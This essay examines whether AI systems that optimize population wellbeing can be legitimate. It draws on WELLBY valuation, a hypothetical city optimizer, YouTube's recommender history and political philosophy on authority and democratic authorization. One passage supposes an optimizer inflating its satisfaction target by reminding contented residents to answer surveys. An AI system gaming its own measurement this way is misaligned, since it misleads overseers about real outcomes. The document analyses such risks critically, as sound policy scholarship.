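# Legitimacy conditions for AI systems that optimize population wellbeing

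## What it means to optimize a population's wellbeing

Wellbeing optimization means using software to raise a measure of how well people's lives are going. Governments already ask residents how satisfied they are with their lives, and online platforms already ask users whether they liked what they saw. An AI system could try to raise such a measure by repeatedly adjusting public services, messages or the order of a news feed. Whoever ran that system would hold power over the people whose lives it measures. Legitimacy concerns whether anyone may hold that power, and on what terms. This question arises even if the system does make people more satisfied.

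A system that optimizes a population's wellbeing starts from a *wellbeing indicator*, a number meant to measure how well people's lives are going. The *target* is the indicator that the operators set the system to raise, and *weights* determine how much each person, group or part of life counts in it. The target, its weights and its constraints together make up the *objective*. The *optimizer* is the software that chooses actions to raise the target. It can act only through *levers*, the things its operators allow it to change, such as a budget share, a place in a queue, a message or the order of a feed. The optimizer uses feedback by comparing new measurements with its predictions and adjusting its next choice.

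A thermostat has nearly all of these parts, but nobody asks whether its use is legitimate. A system that optimizes a population's wellbeing differs in that it measures the state of people's lives and adjusts things they depend on.

### Measuring how well lives go

The simplest indicator comes from one survey question. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics body, asks a large sample of residents "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", to be answered from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Three companion questions cover whether people find what they do worthwhile and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, defends using a single question on the grounds that answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and are about equally reliable across cultures.

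Average wellbeing in the UK was 7.51 in 2025 and stayed between 7.39 and 7.71 from 2019 to 2025, according to World Wellbeing Movement's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026). Becoming widowed or unemployed goes with an average drop of 0.7 points, so a system that moved a whole population's average by a tenth of a point would have a noticeable effect. The same organisation reports, from data for 1996 to 2025, that higher wellbeing raises the governing party's vote share, which gives office-holders an electoral stake in the number.

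Each respondent to a life-satisfaction question decides what matters in a life, whereas in a composite index the people who build it decide. The OECD's Better Life Index collects indicators in eleven domains, including rooms per person, air pollution, the homicide rate and time for leisure. To combine these into a single number, somebody has to put them on a common scale and decide how much clean air makes up for how much unemployment. Without those decisions, the indicators are only a dashboard, which can't give an optimizer the ranking it needs when each of two options does better in some domains.

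British officials measure life satisfaction in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is one point on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* gives the example of a person who rises from 5 to 6 for a year. Gains add up linearly across people and time, so ten people who each gain a tenth of a point for a year produce one WELLBY, as does one person who gains half a point for two years. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* traces this approach to classical utilitarianism, where every individual counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. The calculation therefore assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a step from 8 to 9, which the survey answers do not establish.

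HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a low figure of £10,000 and a high one of £16,000, in 2019 prices. If a trial shows that a policy raised participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials may count £2,600 per person per year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains how the range was set. The lower bound keeps the WELLBY consistent with the value government already places on a quality-adjusted life year, a measure of health that combines length and quality of life. The upper bound comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction.

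Analysts have to uprate the £13,000 figure to the base year of their appraisal, so the cash amount has grown. *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025), a policy brief from the London School of Economics, gives £15,920 in 2024 prices. The official starting figure appears unchanged. HM Treasury's general appraisal manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government planned to update that guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 edition and announced no revision.

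The WELLBY also leaves out children under 10, who make up roughly 11 per cent of the UK population, because the life-satisfaction question does not suit them. Bahl presents a proposal for a parallel children's unit to fill the gap. In appraisal, an official can correct the omission by hand. It would be more serious for an optimizer, because a person without a score has, in effect, a weight of zero. If the software closed playgrounds to pay for something adults enjoy, it would count the children's loss only if that loss changed their parents' answers.

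### The objective as a formula

Let p be a policy, meaning one complete setting of the levers, and let s₁(p), s₂(p) and so on be the satisfaction that each of n people would report under it. Each person has a weight w. The objective is then:

Choose the available policy p that maximizes

W(p) = w₁s₁(p) + w₂s₂(p) + … + wₙsₙ(p)

subject to every constraint on p.

A constraint might cap spending or forbid the use of medical records. Weights allow a large enough gain for one person to outweigh a loss for another, but the system may not violate a constraint for any gain in W.

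Any real system would be messier than the formula. Stray points out that a large platform may contain dozens or hundreds of optimizing components, each with its own function, under a few high-level goals. The terms s(p) are a harder problem because they are predictions of what people would report under policies, most of which are never carried out. Nobody can look these values up, so the optimizer has to estimate the causal effect of every option it compares.

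### A city with two groups

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, group A has 80,000 residents with a mean satisfaction of 7.5, about the British average, and group B has 20,000 residents with a mean of 5.0. The gap between the groups is more than three times the drop associated with losing a job or a spouse. Each week the city's system chooses which packages of services to run. In the simplest case, it has two packages that cost the same, and the budget covers only one. If run for a year, package X raises the satisfaction of everyone in group A by 0.10 points, and package Y raises that of everyone in group B by 0.30.

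| | Package X | Package Y |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | 80,000 people in group A | 20,000 people in group B |
| Gain per person | 0.10 points | 0.30 points |
| WELLBYs over a year | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £104 million | £78 million |
| City average afterwards (7.00 before) | 7.08 | 7.06 |
| Gap between the groups afterwards (2.5 before) | 2.6 | 2.2 |

With equal weights the system picks X. The uncertainty about the money value does not affect this result, since the same price multiplies both totals. The software has applied the formula correctly. Because group A is four times as large, any package that lifts its members by more than 0.075 points beats one that lifts group B by 0.30. Equal weights are a choice about who matters, even though they can look neutral. Here they send the money to the people who are already more satisfied, and they would do so again whenever the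 same two packages came up.

Small choices in defining the target also matter. Maximizing the sum of wellbeing and maximizing the average are equivalent while the population is fixed, but not if people can leave. If all of group B moved away, the city's average would rise from 7.0 to 7.5 even though nobody's life had improved, a gain more than six times that of package X. If the target is the sum, the city can raise it by attracting residents.

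The example also assumes the system has information that would be hard to get. Suppose, for illustration, that answers within group A have a standard deviation of two points. To distinguish a true rise of 0.10 from sampling noise, the city would need to survey about 3,000 people before the change and another 3,000 after it, and even then it would often miss the effect. It would also need a comparison group to show that the package, rather than the weather or the economy, caused the rise. Doing this every week for every package is hardly practical. HM Treasury tells analysts to place less confidence in life satisfaction estimates for marginal changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, than for changes in a person's situation, such as unemployment. A continuous optimizer would mostly make marginal changes. In practice, it would probably have to use a proxy that is quicker and cheaper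 to measure than life satisfaction but may not track it.

### Publishing, appraising and optimizing

Governments have used wellbeing indicators for years without building anything like the city's system. Most often, they just publish them. In September 2026, the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reported that about one in four people trusted the UK government and that fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier. Ministers, journalists and voters can use or ignore these figures, and no service changes automatically when one falls.

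Appraisal goes further by using the numbers to inform a decision. The Treasury's guidance gives the example of choosing between two programmes for patients in deprived areas. One costs £2,000 per person and yields an average gain of 0.63 points over a year, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. The other costs £550 and yields 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY, which makes it look like much better value. New Zealand's finance ministry has a comparable tool, CBAx, which agencies use to put a money value on an initiative. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis CBAx* (2026) describes it as a spreadsheet with nearly 300 ready-made impacts across 12 wellbeing domains.

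Appraisal and optimization both involve computing a score and preferring the higher one, but in appraisal the score is advice. HM Treasury states that the Green Book does not set objectives or make policy decisions, and that government does not choose projects solely by their benefit-cost ratios. Officials must also report effects that they cannot express in money, along with the risks and the distribution of gains among groups and places. A minister who saw the table for packages X and Y could notice the widening gap and choose Y, and would then have to answer for that choice. The city's optimizer chooses without this review, so the gap affects its choice only if somebody has written it into the weights or the constraints.

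Decisions also become more frequent. An appraisal concerns one proposal, which officials can publish and opponents can criticize before any money is spent. The city's system makes 52 choices a year, each perhaps too small to attract attention, and it learns from the results of earlier ones. It may also offer different things to different people. Its choices would follow from an objective that someone set beforehand, rather than from the judgement an official once exercised occasionally and in public.

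British policy has at times come close to treating life satisfaction as something to maximize nationally. OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* reports that a 2022 government strategy estimated that lifting the bottom quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. But this estimate put a value on a goal, and the choice of how to reach it was left to the usual departmental and budget processes.

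### Wellbeing inside commercial optimizers

Companies were running optimizers long before anyone proposed using them to optimize wellbeing. YouTube is one of two cases that Stray reconstructed from public documents. When its engineers were building a recommendation system in 2011, Cristos Goodrow, later a vice president of engineering there, argued that the company should maximize watch time instead of views. He reasoned that viewers who watch seven minutes of a ten-minute video are by definition happier than viewers who finish a one-minute video. The company set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day, and in 2016 alone its engineers found around 150 small changes to help reach it, some of which increased watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent.

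The definition assumed too much. Stray contrasts it with research on television, which found that people with incomplete control over their behaviour watch more than they consider best for themselves and have lower wellbeing as a result. YouTube later moved away from it somewhat. From about 2015 it surveyed users on whether particular recommendations had satisfied them, and a 2019 technical paper by its engineers describes a recommender that pursues satisfaction objectives, such as likes and ratings, alongside clicks and other signs of engagement. In 2018 Facebook, Stray's other case, adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for wellbeing in its feed.

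Giving up some engagement did not always cause a lasting loss. When YouTube stopped recommending a class of lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time in the affected group was down by half a per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above its old level. This is the company's own account of a single change, so it does not prove that wellbeing and revenue go together, and Stray does not claim that they do.

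Stray drew a general process for commercial systems from these cases. The operator first identifies a community, thereby deciding whose wellbeing counts. The community could be all users, the residents of one city, or people who have never used the product but live on a quiet street to which a navigation app now sends traffic. The operator then selects a wellbeing metric, ideally with the community's help, and makes it a performance measure for the team that runs the system. The team may write the metric into the algorithm's objective function or use it more broadly to judge design changes. Afterwards, the operator checks how people were actually affected and makes adjustments, replacing the metric if it has begun to cause harm. Stray asks for transparency throughout so that outsiders can take part.

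The managerial step is less obvious, but it matters because a product team responsible for its users' wellbeing can make changes that a ranking algorithm can't. For example, the team could scrap the personalized feed and show posts in chronological order, which no adjustment of the ranking weights would produce.

Neither company had fully followed a process like this. Stray found no record that either had consulted the people it meant to benefit, no figures on how far the new metrics rose, and no evidence about life satisfaction or other broader outcomes. He also objected that both looked at individuals one at a time, because a change that pleases each user separately may still harm a town or a minority within it. A standard from the engineering body IEEE recommends comparing users with non-users before and after an algorithmic change, which would begin to show the change's effects, but in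 2020 Stray knew of no published example of such a comparison.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) surveyed a wider set of recommender systems in *What are you optimizing for?* and found much the same approach throughout. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, train a model on human-labelled examples to detect it, and then adjust the system to show less of it. The method works, but it addresses problems one at a time and usually late, and it favours problems that designers and their friends can see. The survey's closest example of true wellbeing optimization was modest. Researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica showed that a mobile health app could meaningfully improve wellbeing by tailoring suggestions to users' personality types, for instance by recommending social activities to extroverts.

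These accounts stop in 2021, before AI developers released the chatbots that people consult about their health, work and marriages, so they are not evidence of how a developer in 2026 measures its users' wellbeing or trains a model to improve it. They do show that the earlier systems were far from optimizing a population's wellbeing. YouTube had a working optimizer, a powerful way to influence its users and constant feedback, but its target was satisfaction with a video, not with life. The British government has a better indicator and a published monetary value for it, but has connected neither to software that acts by itself. The city's system would need an optimizer like YouTube's and an indicator like the government's, along with reliable weekly estimates of how each package affects each group, which neither YouTube nor the Treasury has had to produce.

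## Legitimacy compared with good results and public approval

Even if the city solved its measurement problems and its system reliably picked the packages that raise life satisfaction most, residents could still ask why the people running it may make those choices for them. They would be asking about legitimacy, the moral permissibility of holding power over others, which is separate from how well anyone uses that power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define power broadly, as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests. They treat legitimacy as a relation between a power-holder and the people subject to the power, so one system may need several justifications. The council that commissions the city's system, the firm that builds it and the officials who run it each hold some power over residents, and a justification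 for the council's power does not automatically cover the firm's.

### Who holds power, how, and for what ends

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to hold it. A good answer to "how" includes rules that people know in advance, equal treatment of like cases and a chance to challenge decisions. Lazar calls the right to hold power "authority" and keeps the word "legitimacy" for the "how" question, but most political philosophers, including Stone and Mittelstadt, call that right "legitimacy".

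Fairness, accuracy and efficiency all belong under "how". An accurate version of the city's system would predict residents' satisfaction correctly, an efficient one would waste little money, and a fair one would apply the same rules to everyone. The system could meet all of these standards even if a contractor installed it overnight without telling the council. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone who invests better than her friend, cares about his wellbeing and follows scrupulous procedures, but still has no right to run his finances. They object that much research on automated decisions overlooks this. Calling a system illegitimate because it is inaccurate or unfair suggests that a better-built system would be entitled to its power.

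Good ends still matter. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it could permissibly enforce its law against murder. Lazar likewise allows that a good enough end can outweigh the objections to unaccountable power, but only if nobody could achieve that end comparably well by less objectionable means. Even then, on Lazar's view, the people subject to the power still have a legitimate complaint. A city choosing service packages every week is rarely in an emergency, so it would usually have time to seek authority first.

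### Public approval

Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of authority on such beliefs, and many social scientists have followed him. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) belongs to this tradition and argues that the public's recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. These beliefs matter in practice because a system that the public rejects may not survive. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple to show that disapproval can put pressure on powerful organisations.

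The beliefs can also be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be more common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, because computed decisions look objective, and because owners often keep secret how the systems work.

Public approval is an especially poor test of legitimacy for a wellbeing optimizer. If higher wellbeing raises the governing party's vote share, as the World Wellbeing Movement reports, a system that succeeds would probably win approval for whoever runs it, whether or not they had any right to run it.

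### The argument that results are enough

The best case for ignoring the "who" question starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Under his normal justification thesis, a person has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by judging for themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, give the example of a wildlife tour guide. The tourists already have reason to stay safe, and the guide knows better than they do when to leave the animals alone. Rubel and colleagues add that the thesis could support smoking bans and helmet laws even where voters oppose them.

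Applied to a wellbeing optimizer, the argument runs:

1. Authority is justified when people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves.
2. The optimizer raises people's wellbeing more than any alternative would.
3. Therefore the optimizer may rule.

Raz's own theory restricts the first premise. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds at least three conditions in the theory. Besides normal justification, directives must reflect reasons that already apply to people (the dependence condition), and authority extends only to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition). The safe dose of a medicine meets this last condition, but the choice of a spouse or a religion probably doesn't, even if software would choose better. All of these affect life satisfaction, and nothing in the objective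 of an optimizer told only to raise the score would keep it from interfering with any of them. Raz's theory would therefore give it authority over at most some of the matters it could influence.

Raz also justifies authority for each person separately, whereas the optimizer succeeds on average. Package X does nothing for group B, so it is not obvious that its members would follow their own reasons better by accepting it. A defender of the optimizer can answer that people have moral reasons as well as selfish ones, perhaps including a reason to support whatever does the most good overall. But group B's members could reasonably dispute that morality requires equal weights, because they start 2.5 points behind.

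It is also unclear what it would mean to *follow* the optimizer. Tourists can accept or ignore a guide's instructions, but the optimizer changes a budget share or a place in a queue, and residents live with the result. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, imagines a virtual society called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Its inhabitants obey no laws because they cannot break any, yet they could still ask what gave the designers the right to rule those acts out. Lazar concludes that theories of authority concerned only with commands, laws and obedience are incomplete.

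Even when a system gives advice, people need some way to know that they should take it. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's directives don't help someone who finds it as hard to identify them reliably as to identify the underlying reasons. He thinks that in a society with many outlooks, citizens either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. His argument depends on empirical conjectures about politics, which a system with a long public record of success might weaken. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that people can judge a track record without understanding the reasoning behind it. But they must be able to evaluate the results, and Rost doubts that they could if the ruler were a machine far more capable than they are.

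The second premise assumes that everyone already knows what counts as more wellbeing. Package X wins if everyone counts equally, but package Y wins if each person in group B counts for more than one and a third times as much as each person in group A. So the optimizer does best only relative to its objective, and its results cannot show who was entitled to set that objective. The premise also treats reported satisfaction as a summary of all of a person's reasons. People keep promises and join protests even when doing so makes them less satisfied, and some value having a say whatever the outcome, which economists call procedural utility.

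Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, raises the further problem that the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose residents' meetings in the city produced two packages that the system's designers had never thought of, one worth 1,000 WELLBYs more than X and the other worth 2,000 more. A council that mistakenly chose the worse of these would still do better than an optimizer that correctly chose X over Y. The designers could add the new packages to the system's options, but only after a more open process had discovered them.

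### From expertise to rule

Anyone who grants both premises must still show why doing better gives someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls skipping this step the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know more than others about what a society should do, and has elsewhere acknowledged that such knowledge seems to give them a claim to power. But he objects that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though views that merely express a wish to dominate others do not. Even if the pope knew God's will, that knowledge would not entitle him to coerce atheists. Similarly, a resident who doubts that survey answers capture a good life may be wrong, but her doubt would still count against a justification that assumes they do.

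The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced. He replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and said that some bosses are legitimate.

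Estlund then has to explain why majorities pass the test, and his explanation in *Democratic Authority* depends partly on results. Tossing a coin between two candidates would be as fair as holding a vote, since everyone would equally have no influence on the outcome, yet almost nobody would accept it. Estlund infers that democratic decisions get some of their force from a procedure that tends to do better than chance. Similarly, a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong because trials are fairly reliable. In his view, results help justify the procedure, but getting the best results does not entitle anyone to take over.

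The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff offer an objection that would apply even if every resident agreed that the system worked. On this relational view of equality, as Stone and Mittelstadt explain it, living together always limits people's freedom, and the problem arises when some people decide for others on unequal terms. Democracy removes the inequality by giving everyone equal influence over collective decisions. The people who chose equal weights for the city, and who could change them tomorrow, would have a power that other residents lack, even if software is nobody's social superior, as a defender of the optimizer might argue.

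### The instrumentalist replies

Richard Arneson's *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) rejects the idea that equal influence has this kind of importance. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and instrumentalists deny that anyone has a basic right to such power. They hold that every claim to it, including a voter's, must be justified by what that power does for the people it affects. Democracy usually passes that test. But if some other arrangement reliably produced morally better outcomes over the long run, keeping democracy would mean imposing worse lives on some people for the sake of everyone's equal standing. In the city, a council that achieved only half the gain from package X would forgo 4,000 WELLBYs a year, or £52 million at the Treasury's price, and the residents who lost out might care very little about equal influence.

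Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan claims that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling, not that expertise entitles anyone to rule. An ignorant electorate would therefore also have to justify its authority.

In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra defended government by AI on the basis of its results. He considered objections about people's need to take part in politics, participation as a source of legitimacy, machines' lack of morality, transparency and accountability. He concluded that none of them rules out government by a sufficiently capable AI, provided that people keep control and backup mechanisms and decide society's fundamental goals themselves. He thought such a system might even improve participation.

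John Danaher is much less hopeful. He uses "algocracy" for governance that relies on data-mining and predictive analytics to constrain and control behaviour. *Algocracy as Hypernudging* (Danaher, 2017) summarises his earlier argument, modelled on Estlund's case against rule by experts. He argues that because algorithmic systems are likely to be opaque and hard to understand, people would become less able to take part in decisions or challenge them. They would be subject to the system without meaningfully creating or controlling it. He reviewed several ways of resisting or accommodating the change and judged that they would probably fail.

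Sætra and Danaher disagree mainly about whether people who choose the goals can tell if a machine is pursuing them. In the city's system, any resident could read the formula and check that equal weights favour package X, but the predicted satisfaction scores might come from a model that no official understands. Rost notes that democracies can delegate power to central banks because legislatures can monitor them and take the power back. Sætra's conditions assume something similar, and Danaher's argument gives reason to doubt that assumption.

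Even if Sætra is right, his defence does not show that the optimizer may rule, because he would let software choose only the means. People would still set the goals, and they would need a right to do so. Arneson's argument is harder to answer because he denies that equal influence matters apart from its effects. But it gives only limited support to an optimizer that just raises average wellbeing, because his standard is morally better outcomes, and a higher average may not be morally better.

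### Consent, public reason and democratic authorization

If results do not confer a right to rule, that right must come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three candidates that political philosophers developed mainly for the state.

Consent turns another person's power into an expression of one's own freedom, but only if it is informed and voluntary. Automated systems make both conditions harder to meet. People often do not know that a system is deciding about them, and a full technical explanation might not help many of them. They may also have no reasonable alternative, because there is only one provider, every provider uses similar software, or the one that uses something different is too far away. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems. An app that suggests evening walks to people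 who signed up for it might qualify, but a system that sets a city's budget could not.

The city also cannot claim that residents consent by using its services. Estlund rejects the same argument for the state's authority. Requiring consent lets people decide whether to be under an authority, and people who consent without realising it have not decided anything.

In John Rawls's version of public reason, power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, whether or not everyone actually agrees to it. Defenders of that power must therefore appeal to widely shared beliefs and forms of reasoning. This works best for basic matters such as equal political rights. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason cannot settle the details of a system's design. Reasonable people disagree, for instance, about how many harmless defendants a court should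 detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend. Similarly, shared principles might rule out giving group B a weight of zero, but they are unlikely to establish whether the weight should be 1 or 1.5. Stone and Mittelstadt make exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, where the questions may be fundamental enough for public reason to settle, and for groups whose members already share many beliefs.

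Democratic authorization can settle disagreements that shared reasons do not resolve, because it relies on people having equal influence over the decision. Representatives can act for the public if voters choose them in free elections, judge them on clear proposals and can contest what they do. Voters do not have to make technical choices. A legislature authorizes insurers to sell policies and limits how they do so, without setting anyone's premium. A council could similarly set the terms for an optimizer and leave the statistics to specialists.

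Democratic authorization has weaknesses too. Wealth and education give some citizens much more influence than others, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, which falls as influence becomes less equal. A majority may also authorize something terrible. Rubel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that legitimacy cannot rest on citizens' wills alone because people are sometimes badly mistaken. In her view, decisions should follow established moral knowledge where it exists, and democratic procedures should settle the rest. Automation adds the risk that a system will do more than the vote authorized. For example, councillors may approve a target and a budget without realizing that a contractor's choice of proxy will determine which residents benefit. Even so, Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), in the journal version of *Legitimate power, illegitimate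 automation*, judge democratic authorization more promising and more widely applicable than consent or public reason.

### Does automation create a new power?

An elected council already has authority over its services, and it might see the optimizer as just a new tool for exercising that authority. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people directly in more decisions about AI and argues that they rest on weak grounds. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, his position is that AI does not create new demands for legitimation, because organisations use it within systems that are already coercive or because it does not make coercion more pervasive.

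They answer that he is looking for the wrong thing, because a change in the parties or the kind of power matters even if the amount of coercion stays the same. Their example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend and that American courts have used in pretrial detention decisions. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over a power that had belonged to the state. It also changed the power of judges, who could now rely on scores that were difficult to examine.

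The test has limits, since almost any software changes how officials work. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an insurer or employer may need no new authority to use automation within powers it already has. The Treasury's appraisal method would probably pass on the same grounds, because ministers still make the decision. The city's optimizer would not pass, because it makes the choice itself and would give whoever builds the prediction model a say in which group benefits. Stone and Mittelstadt have the stronger case on the optimizer, but their remedy is close to Himmelreich's, because they support his suggestion of using existing legislatures and regulators instead of new forms of mass participation.

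### Does a platform need the same justification as a state?

Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A platform governs in this sense when it decides what its users can say to each other and which posts they will see, even though it cannot tax or imprison them as a state can. A single ranking decision may matter little to the person it affects, but the total effect of these decisions on public debate is large.

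Lazar argues that exercising such power requires a right to do so as well as good rules. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. He considers its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. He makes a related criticism of companies that describe their AI models as aligned with human values. Making a model behave better helps with the question of what power is for, but it doesn't settle who gave the company the right to choose the values. A platform that replaced watch time with life satisfaction as its target would be open to the same criticism.

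Not every company needs an election to be legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that the right source of legitimacy depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome it would be to legitimate, and Lazar accepts that the demands are lighter when the stakes are low. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to how much justification a system needs. A municipal app that suggests walks to volunteers needs less than a private feed that influences what much of the population believes. A large platform may also find democratic authorization harder to obtain than a city does, since its users live under many governments and do not form a single electorate. National legislatures can set terms for what the platform does within their borders, as they do for insurers. Those terms would give it a limited right to operate there, which it could not extend by claiming to have made users happier.

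## Objections to governing by happiness, and what automation changes

Economists debated whether governments should maximize happiness before anyone proposed using software to do it, and the plan they debated resembles the city's formula. *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) proposes that government make wellbeing its goal and measure it by life satisfaction until a better measure is available. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) opposes the plan and quotes the resulting rule that officials should rank all possible policies by the extra happiness each generates per pound.

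Most of the critics support measuring happiness. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) say they are euphoric about happiness research, and they signed guidelines calling for national wellbeing indicators. They want the findings to inform voters and politicians, but they object to having government maximize the indicator. Their arguments assumed a bureaucracy that calculates slowly and politicians who act on the results. An AI optimizer changes both assumptions, which makes some of the objections more serious and parts of others less so.

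### Governments have reasons to manipulate the index

Frey and Stutzer start from what politicians want. Happiness H depends on things the government can influence, X, and on things it can't, Z, such as people's ages and genes. Votes V depend on happiness, but also directly on X and on outside events Y. Politicians have an objective of their own, G, which combines the population's happiness with the private benefits of office, P, and their party's ideology, I:

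H = H(X, Z)

V = V(H, X, Y)

G = G(H, P, I), subject to V ≥ V′

Here V′ is the vote that a government needs to stay in power. A government that expects to win easily chooses X to maximize G, while one in danger of losing chooses it to maximize votes. Neither maximizes happiness, except in the special case where votes respond to policy in the same way as happiness does.

*Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) claims that this case is close to reality, because wellbeing is the outcome that most determines whether a government gets re-elected. But voters know only their own lives at first hand and learn how everyone else is doing from published figures. A politician can therefore benefit from better figures even if people's lives haven't improved.

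Governments have often manipulated an indicator instead of improving what it measures. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, describe how Britain in the 1980s tied its headline unemployment count to the number of people registered for benefits, so that every restriction on benefits also lowered official unemployment. All but one of the many changes lowered the number. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, explain how a government could do the same to a happiness index. It could leave prisoners out of the survey, follow up with non-respondents only in prosperous districts, discard low answers as insincere, or adopt a different measure when the old one gives disappointing results. If surveyors in the city gave up on group B so easily that only half of its members were represented, the reported average would be 7.22 instead of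 7.00, a rise nearly three times as large as package X's.

Frijters and colleagues concede that survey designers can easily manipulate life satisfaction scores. They compare the measure with the quality-adjusted life year in health, which began as a crude measure and improved over decades as people challenged it. Frey and Stutzer suggest an independent statistics body modelled on central banks, but note that nobody has yet tested how well it would work. Frey and Gallus propose publishing many indicators, since a government would struggle to distort them all at once. An optimizer needs one target, but the city could keep the other indicators outside the objective and use them to check the optimizer.

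Automation helps with part of this problem because the city has to write down its objective, including who counts and by how much, before the software can run. If the city logs every version and deposits copies with an outside auditor, an official can't drop prisoners from the population without leaving a record. A minister who quietly changes priorities leaves no comparable record. The log doesn't prevent such changes, though, and it covers only the software, so it wouldn't show that surveyors had stopped visiting homes in group B's streets.

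The same software could also distort the index without anyone intending it to, whereas Frey and Stutzer's politicians had to decide to cheat. Suppose the optimizer is allowed to send survey reminders, and average scores rise after it reminds contented residents. It will send more of those reminders because higher scores follow, which is also why it would fund a successful clinic. Automation therefore makes accidental tampering with the measurements more likely, although it makes deliberate tampering with the objective easier to detect.

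### Citizens have reasons to answer strategically

Respondents can distort the score too. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that sends money to regions with low reported satisfaction, which gives residents a reason to understate theirs. Frey and Gallus expect left-wing voters to understate their happiness under a right-wing government and right-wing voters to overstate it. Respondents risk nothing by lying, because nobody can observe how happy they really are. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, knows of no survey method that would make honesty the best strategy. He adds that people may resist, or answer carelessly, if they feel like components in an engineering problem.

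Frijters and colleagues list lying by respondents among the disadvantages of using life satisfaction as a measure, but they also present considerable evidence that the answers are informative. Friends and relatives give similar ratings of a respondent's happiness. Low job satisfaction predicts quitting, and low satisfaction among married people predicts separation. Only about one per cent of people in two large British and German surveys skip the question. This evidence is persuasive for surveys with little at stake, but it can't establish how people would answer if their replies affected the services they receive. Frey and Stutzer agree that strategic answers are unlikely while the survey has no link to a specific policy.

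People have little incentive to misreport their happiness in an annual national survey, because one person in a sample of 3,000 who lowers her answer by five points moves the average by less than 0.002. Frey and Gallus assume that most people would hardly hesitate to misreport, but they offer no data, and many people may not bother.

The city's system gives residents more reason to misreport their happiness. It makes a decision every week, so they can learn which answers tend to precede which services. Because it rewards reported gains, simply sounding miserable would not work. Members of group B would do better to report an improvement after receiving package Y. Their reported gain from Y is currently 0.30 points, and the system would choose Y over X if that figure rose above 0.40. This would happen if just over one in ten of them exaggerated by a single point. The incentive would be stronger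 still if the software used each person's answers to set that person's own services.

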